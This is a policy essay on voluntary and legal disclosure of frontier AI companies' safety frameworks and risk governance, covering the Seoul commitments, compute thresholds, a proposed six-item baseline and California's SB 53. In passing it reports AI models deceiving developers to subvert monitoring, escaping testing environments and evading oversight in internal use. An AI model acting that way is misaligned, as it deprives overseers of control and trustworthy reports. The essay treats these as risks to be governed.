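# How governments can encourage AI companies to disclose their risk governance and have their safety frameworks assessed

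## What companies have promised and what a safety framework is

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in the world. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their systems can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These abilities also bring severe risks. A model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon, help attackers break into critical infrastructure, or act against its operators' wishes in ways they fail to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

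Companies hold most of the evidence about these risks. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests, while officials mostly don't. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. But a government can't easily produce the missing evidence itself, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the companies run internal systems more capable than anything they release. It also can't count on the market to make companies careful, because much of the harm from an accident or an attack would fall on people who never bought the product, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

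### The White House and Seoul promises

Governments began by asking companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own. The White House announced the first large set in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

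The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. The companies would:

1. test models for dangerous abilities and flaws before major releases, partly with outside experts (the field calls this red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults;
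5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the best model the company already has. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than its best, and those promises would not cover it. The companies intended all the promises to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

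The eight promises contain no rule about when a company must stop. A company could test a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of them. The promises also don't specify who inside the company decides whether to release a model.

The Seoul commitments went further on both points. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, which brings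 the total to 20.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out eight clauses under three outcomes. Each company that signed it promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it handles severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They promise to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they will stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below them. Governments may have a say in setting the thresholds, "as appropriate". Apart from that, each company sets its own thresholds, measures how close it is to them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

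The second outcome, accountability, takes up a single clause. Companies commit to "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assigning people the roles and resources to carry out the other commitments. The clause doesn't specify what kind of governance is required, so a company with one overworked safety manager and one with an independent risk office could both claim to meet it.

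The third outcome is transparency to outsiders. Companies promise to be open about how they carry out the other clauses, except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate. Both exceptions are reasonable, since publishing a dangerous recipe that a model produced in testing, for example, would increase risk. But the signatories named no one to judge whether an exception applies, so in practice each company judges for itself. The last clause is weaker still, because companies only promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks "if at all", and a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

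The Seoul commitments date from May 2024, when the UK government published *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) on the opening day of the Seoul summit. Writers sometimes date them to 2023, the year of both the White House commitments and the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in November. The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on both. The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed a list of current best practices that matches the eight White House promises almost item for item.

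Companies have kept signing pledges since. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which mostly covers governance: internal controls, outside audits and an independent board-level committee to review reports on those controls. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no mechanism to enforce it. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Two European pledges followed within weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which *AI firms sign Macron's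 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a French safety group soon criticised as toothless. The ten Dumfries House Principles came in December, and *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

### Inside a safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which companies call by different names. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks and counted twelve in December 2025, all from companies among the 20 Seoul signatories.

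Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes at length, covers three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm.

Companies use the threat model to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, real help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Because the year is fixed, small increases in risk across successive models add up. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies, and by that measure each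 model in a series could add a little risk without any one of them appearing to be the problem. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent with no human involved.

OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, and to have security controls in place while it develops the model. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Researchers call this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a specified capability, the company must take a specified action.

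A framework also needs a part on decisions and oversight, because somebody has to decide whether the "if" has happened and whether the "then" is enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

Other companies follow the same outline with very different details. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public tests. Nvidia gives each model a risk score from one to five, and a model that scores five needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve addressed accountability, but METR included stated intentions, so an intention to explore outside oversight counted the same as an annual audit.

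### Risk governance and its six parts

How well thresholds and safeguards work depends on the people applying them, often under deadline and with a rival about to launch. Risk governance determines who makes decisions about risk, who may challenge them, who audits them and who is told about them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides risk governance into six parts, drawing on banking, aviation and other industries.

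Decision-making comes first. Each risk has an owner, a named senior manager responsible for it. The managers have go/no-go rules agreed in advance and a quick way to escalate when a risk changes.

A company also needs someone senior, often called the chief risk officer, who runs the risk process, advises managers and challenges their decisions without making those decisions. The roles are separate because a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date is badly placed to question the launch. In many industries, a standing team of specialists, called the central risk function, supports this officer and prepares the information that management and the board see.

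Audits are checks by people with no stake in the result. Internal auditors work for the company but report to a committee of the board, so the managers they examine can't quietly suppress their findings. External auditors bring technical skills that the internal team may lack. According to the framework, risk management can become performative without regular audits.

The board oversees senior management, usually through an audit or risk committee, and is responsible for considering the long term. Some companies add another body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

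Culture is the part of risk governance that involves everyone else at the company. The engineer who notices that a model behaves oddly may be five levels below the person who approves its release, and bad news tends to get softened or dropped on the way up because people at every level have reasons to pass on good news. The usual remedies are protection for staff who speak up, including anonymous reporting, and leaders who visibly want to hear bad news.

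The sixth part is transparency, which means telling outsiders what the risks are, how the company governs them and what has gone wrong. Without it, outsiders can't know whether the first five parts exist.

A reader can check a published framework for each part, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did with Microsoft's. It gave zero for two parts because the framework didn't mention anyone who challenges management's decisions or a central risk function. A line about passing test documentation to executives scored 25%. A reference to independent internal audit scored 50%, because it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the safeguards themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. Microsoft may well have a good risk function, but an outsider can't tell from the framework, which is a large part of the case for asking companies to disclose more.

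### Four levels of government action

A government that wants more than this can act at four levels of increasing force.

A government can ask companies to sign voluntary commitments, as the White House and the hosts of the Seoul summit did. A company that refuses, or signs and does little, risks only damage to its reputation.

A government can offer companies rewards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs and adheres to it can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, describes the benefit in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* as less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. This reward has value only because the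 Act is binding, but other rewards don't depend on a binding law.

A government can require a company to publish or report how it manages risk, while still letting the company choose its own methods. Or it can require particular practices, such as a given test before release or a given standard of security. The EU AI Act takes this second approach in its safety requirements for general-purpose models.

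A promise made at the first level can become legally binding at the third. When the Seoul commitments came out, Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said that they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 has since taken a similar approach, obliging large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The requirement to comply means that a company that ignores its own framework now breaks a legal duty, where previously it risked embarrassment, even though the state wrote none of the thresholds.

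The company still writes the rules itself, so a duty to follow them also gives it a reason to write rules that are hard to break. A regulator could hold a company, at least roughly, to something like OpenAI's biological threshold by recruiting novices, giving them the model and seeing how far they get. By contrast, G42's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for "strict, proactive measures" when a model's capabilities could facilitate cybersecurity threats. This wording is so vague that it is hard to see how a company could violate it.

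## Choosing which companies to cover and what to ask of them

A government that wants companies to publish better frameworks has to decide which companies should write one and what it should contain. Both decisions are still open in California a year after Senate Bill 53 passed. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count them among the early decisions that will shape for years how the state manages AI risk.

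### Four coverage rules

The simplest rule is to cover whichever companies sign. The 20 Seoul signatories are on a public list, so nobody has to measure anything, and a company of any size can join. But a company can also stay off the list, as DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, have done. Signing is also weak evidence of good governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, gave Mistral, a signatory, an F for both its safety framework and its governance in July 2026. Alibaba, which hasn't signed, got a D- for both.

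Governments that want to choose the companies themselves have mostly selected them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

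The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats more than 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video. This threshold is low enough that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The heavier safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations, where the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this second threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice can therefore be due before training ends.

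California's compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

Compute thresholds are attractive because they cover very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a handful can afford training runs that large, once or twice a year each, so the rest of the industry carries almost no burden. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, in only about 20 months.

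A compute threshold can also miss capable models, because a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, or let a model do more work each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations but might take only 10²⁴ if the model samples many answers and reasons for longer. It concludes that compute is still useful as a first screen, which seems right.

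California uses revenue to judge whether a developer can afford a risk department, though revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous the developer's models are. A developer above the compute threshold counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a framework, while all frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report before releasing a new model, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs instead, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses. Spending is probably the better measure for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet, because under the revenue rule it could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without having to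 write a framework.

A capability test addresses governments' concerns most directly. The Seoul commitments use one, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models. Because that definition is relative, a model that could help a novice build a weapon in 2026 may fall outside it by 2028 as better models appear, even though it could still give the same help. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) avoids this problem with a definition that covers highly capable models whose dangerous abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Under either definition, a company can't be sure what its model can do until it has trained it, and somebody has to judge the results. The EU has a capability test alongside its compute threshold, and the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge observes that the Commission retains broad discretion to decide which models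 match "the most advanced".

California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions that determine which companies its law covers, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a company can tell early that it is covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A training-compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, because a company plans its training runs in advance. It does badly on the third, because no government has an independent technical way to confirm the figure a company reports. A capability test has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A government institute with access to a model can verify the result by running its own tests, but it can only do so late and with a lot of work.

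The department can only recommend changes. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without new legislation, which matters because the technology is changing quickly.

### Trying the rules on four companies

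The rules give different answers for different kinds of company.

| Rule | Rich laboratory with products | Small developer | Open-weight Chinese developer | Company that only deploys others' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory list | If it signs | If it signs, as Magic did | Zhipu yes, DeepSeek no | If it signs |
| Compute above 10²⁵ (EU) | Yes | Only after a very large training run | Depends on the model; DeepSeek's V3 falls below | No, unless it retrains the model heavily |
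| Revenue above $500 million, used alone | Yes | No | Alibaba yes, a start-up probably not | Yes, if it is big enough |
| Capability test | Yes | If its model is good enough | If its model is good enough | No |

A revenue threshold alone would needlessly require a large bank with a customer-service chatbot to write a framework for catastrophic risk, as the last column shows. California therefore applies it only to companies already above the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this combination of thresholds as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies.

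DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is the hardest case. It reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and 3% of the Californian one, yet many people compared the model with the best American systems of the time. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it, and the company can't withdraw it. EU law exempts some openly licensed models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk.

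Even a rule that formally covers such a company may be hard to apply. A government can set conditions for selling in its market, but downloading a model from a foreign website involves no sale. The government might do better to ask domestic cloud companies that host the model to publish which model they run and what evidence of testing they have seen. It could also accept documents that the developer already produces at home. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Chinese firms have stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators because of China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting and its voluntary technical standards.

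Companies that build on others' models mostly fall outside both laws. In California, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the full 10²⁶ operations, so fine-tuning another company's model isn't enough. In the EU, a company that modifies a model may become its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the compute at which a new model would count as a systemic risk. Much smaller changes can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission can still treat a smaller change as significant, case by case, but according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the company is then responsible only for its modification.

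A sensible government would probably combine the rules. It would use compute to draw up a first list, then let an expert body add a company whose model turns out to be dangerous or remove one whose large model is harmless. Revenue or spending would decide how much paperwork each company must file, and companies not on the list could join voluntarily.

### What companies already document

A baseline is easier to defend if competitors have already published what it requires, because that is the best evidence that companies can meet it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against a long list of criteria in December 2025. The median score for risk governance was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. Microsoft scored zero for two parts of its risk governance.

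The companies with the strongest models didn't always score highest on governance. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came second with 38%, ahead of OpenAI with 35%, Meta with 15% and Google DeepMind with 12%. But G42's framework also has a very vague cybersecurity threshold, so a company can describe its committees precisely without clearly defining the dangers they are meant to deal with.

Companies were best at saying how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on go/no-go rules, and six of those scored 75%. They were much worse at describing anyone who might object:

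- Only G42 had a formal management committee for risk, made up of named posts such as its general counsel and head of technology risk.
- Only Anthropic scored well for an executive risk officer, at 75%. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, though, so it isn't clear whether the officer is there to challenge those decisions or to make them.
- Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. The best score was Microsoft's 50%.
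- None had a full central risk function. Nvidia came closest, also with 50%.

SaferAI also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found at any assessed company on every criterion. For risk governance it was 75%, nearly four times the median. So a government could ask for much more than the typical company offers while asking only for provisions that some company has already written down. The number is slightly artificial, because no company has tried to combine G42's committee, OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's risk officer and Nvidia's safety drills, and a written provision may not describe what a company does in practice.

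These scores describe the frameworks of 2025, and several companies have rewritten theirs since. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions. These weaknesses seem similar to those of the 2025 frameworks, but the institute and SaferAI use different criteria, so the institute's grades don't measure how far any company's 2025 score has moved.

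### A six-item baseline

A government could ask every covered company for the six items below. The wordings are illustrative.

| Item | What the company publishes | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule | When it will hold back a model, and who decides | "We will not release models that pose unacceptable risks." | "We release a model above our biology threshold only after the chief executive signs a report that the listed safeguards passed the listed tests. We publish the date of signature." |
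| Risk officer | The officer's name, powers and reporting line | "Safety is everyone's responsibility." | "The chief risk officer runs no product team and can refer any release decision to the board. We announce a change of officer within 14 days." |
| Oversight committee | Its members, powers and yearly number of meetings | "Senior leaders oversee AI risk." | "The committee meets at least every three months and sees the test results before each release. The board can reverse a release decision." |
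| Tests and internal reports | The test schedule and who receives the results | "We test our models regularly." | "We test our most capable model every three months and send the results to the committee within two weeks." |
| Audit | The auditor's name, access, scope and conclusions | "We seek outside input where appropriate." | "Each year an outside auditor with access to our internal records checks whether we followed this framework and whether the safeguards worked. We publish the conclusions unedited by 31 March." |
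| Changes | Dated versions, with reasons | "We will update this policy as the science develops." | "We review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days." |

Most of this has a precedent. Naver promises to test every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. G42 promises its governance board a report on capability tests at least every six months, and an external audit every year. OpenAI lets its board reverse management's decisions. The March 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve frameworks, all of which included something about future updates. The wording on changes follows California's law, which requires large developers to review their frameworks yearly and to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark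 AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

A commitment is checkable if an outsider could describe the evidence that would show the company had broken it. A four-month gap between two dated reports would show that a company had broken a commitment to test quarterly, but no evidence could show that it had failed to test "regularly". Commitments that leave the judgement to the company are also uncheckable. Under its framework, Meta brings in outside experts "where relevant", and G42 seeks outside advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate", so either company could consult nobody without breaking its commitment.

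One objection to checkable promises is that they encourage box-ticking. For example, a committee can meet four times a year as promised, but for only ten minutes each time. Anthropic's framework has a subtler version of this problem. It commits the company to a third-party review about once a year, which is easy to verify, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The audit item therefore covers both. Auditors need internal evidence to judge whether procedures worked, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for "deep, secure access to non-public information" so that companies stop "grading their own homework".

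The list leaves out risk culture because eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on it, and a company's written claim that it responds well to bad news would prove very little. An anonymous reporting channel for staff would be the best candidate for a seventh item.

### Low bar or high bar

The argument for a low baseline starts with the least careful developer, which may cause the most harm. If a modest list persuades that company to name someone responsible and write down when it would stop, officials have gained something and can ask for more later. Detailed rules may also go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

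A baseline can be so low that companies already meet it. If a government asked only for a release rule and an update policy, nearly all twelve companies could sign without changing anything they do, and could then show customers the government's approval. Asking for all six items would require even the leading companies to make substantial changes. Anthropic's framework had no risk committee, G42's had no clearly defined risk officer, and OpenAI's had no commitment to an audit of whether the company follows it.

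Whether a government should ask for two items or six depends on which companies would refuse the longer list. If a few careless companies would accept two items but refuse six, the shorter list is better, even though the government then asks less of other companies. If the careless companies would refuse both lists, or accept the shorter one and change nothing, the government gains little by asking less of everyone else. Nobody can know how they will respond until the government makes the offer.

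One way round the problem is to ask every company for all six disclosures but not, at first, for all six practices. A company with no internal or external auditor would have to state under its own name that it has none, and explain why. This takes little effort, so few companies would have a good excuse to stay out. A small developer could reasonably explain, for example, that it has 30 employees and relies on an outside director instead. Companies might repeat the same bland excuse every year, so the option to explain instead of comply should expire, perhaps after a year for large developers. The six companies that agreed to the Joint Commitment in September 2026 hardly need this option, because they have already promised outside auditors and a board-level committee.

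Some politicians now want much stricter requirements than any that companies have volunteered to meet. The California governor's office recommended in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A British parliamentary committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including no definition of acceptable risk, no independent checks on safety claims and no stronger safeguards for releases that can't be undone.

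These proposals start from the harm a government wants to prevent, while SaferAI's peer ceiling starts from what companies have already written, so the two can lead to very different standards. The ceiling for internal audit was only 50%, because that was the best score any company achieved. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference, so a baseline copied from peers would omit that promise. Those scores don't show that the promise is unreasonable, because companies share an interest in avoiding it. Competitors won't introduce a practice by themselves if it embarrasses or delays all of them.

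Peer practice is also a poor guide when risks change faster than companies update their frameworks. The Governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Most of those incidents happened after companies wrote the frameworks that SaferAI scored, so a government that copied the best frameworks would repeat their omissions. For risks like these, a government has to look at what went wrong, or how older industries such as aviation handle comparable failures, and ask for the safeguard even if no AI company has offered it yet.

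## Getting companies to publish their risk governance

Governments can ask companies to disclose their risk governance through a voluntary questionnaire, as the G7 does, or require disclosure by law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let each company design its own safety framework but require it to publish and follow that framework.

### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that December. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that researches economic policy, launched a questionnaire so that companies could show how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the questionnaire, which has 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them and securing systems, publishing information about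 models, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

A company answers in its own words and at any length, and the OECD publishes the answers online under the company's name. The OECD warns on its list of submissions that it doesn't review or verify reports before publishing them, and that taking part doesn't mean the OECD endorses a company's practices.

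The OECD had published 19 reports by the start of May 2025 and 24 by late November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed that year, while Meta and xAI didn't. Most of the other filers don't build frontier models. They include telephone companies, consultants and a South Korean preparatory school. In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with different questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use them, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By 19 November its list had 35 reports for 2026, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. Mistral and Amazon had pledged in May but weren't on it yet.

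The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analysed 20 of the first reports. According to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, larger technology firms had more advanced ways of testing for risk, and companies were building AI governance into their existing committees and boards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Several participants said that writing the report had helped them by making legal, technical and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what. This evidence is encouraging, but it consists of unchecked accounts from companies that chose to take part.

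Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports from 2025 and were less impressed. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one mostly described models, so the reports are hard to compare. Most didn't clearly separate what the company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave an error rate or a score.

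Part of the trouble was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company with a one-page privacy policy can truthfully answer yes. Some of the leading developers, which could have given the most detail, instead pointed to documents they had already published, which they can edit at any time.

Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports, saying it would penalise honesty. A company that admits to a gap might indeed rank below one that keeps quiet about the same gap. But Bogen and colleagues note that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose weaknesses, and if customers can't tell a good report from a poor one, the company with the better practices gets little credit for them.

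The OECD could fix much of this with little effort by asking companies for names, dates and numbers. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions about who has authority over high-risk decisions, whether safety teams are independent of product teams, and whether anyone has audited the answers. Better questions still wouldn't persuade a company to file a report if it prefers not to.

### California's Senate Bill 53, step by step

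Senator Scott Wiener's office presented Senate Bill 53, which he wrote, as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. Without a law, a company that publishes its thresholds takes on work and possible embarrassment that a silent competitor avoids. Singer and colleagues, in their guide to carrying out the law, add that a disclosure law is partly a way to collect evidence for later rules, because governments that act too early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed.

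The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its full text is in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

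A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Seven are familiar from the voluntary frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, updates, internal governance and the use of recognised standards. The company must also explain how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, and how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The tenth topic is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

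**Reports at release.** When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a short report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in the model documentation it already publishes. A company that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a report.

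**Summaries of internal risk.** Large developers have a separate duty to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are likely to become more important. Singer and colleagues warn that California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, and a company would probably use such a system internally well before selling it to customers.

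**Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
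- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and the model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about them.

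**Whistleblowers.** A developer can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or prevent them from reporting it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, but must not share a report with anyone accused in it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

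The weakness of the law's new whistleblower protections is that they cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which probably leaves out a product engineer who stumbles on a problem. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025) is titled *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but "illusion" seems too strong, since California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report violations.

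**Fines.** Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Whether $1 million outweighs the cost of complying is discussed later, with other incentives. Smaller frontier developers must also publish release reports and report incidents, but the clause on fines doesn't mention them.

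### What New York and Illinois do differently

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compares the three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. All three require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, so the differences between the laws matter more than the text they share.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this office as New York's main addition. A permanent office can learn to read frameworks closely and ask follow-up questions. An emergency-management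 agency may find this harder because it also has to respond to floods and wildfires.

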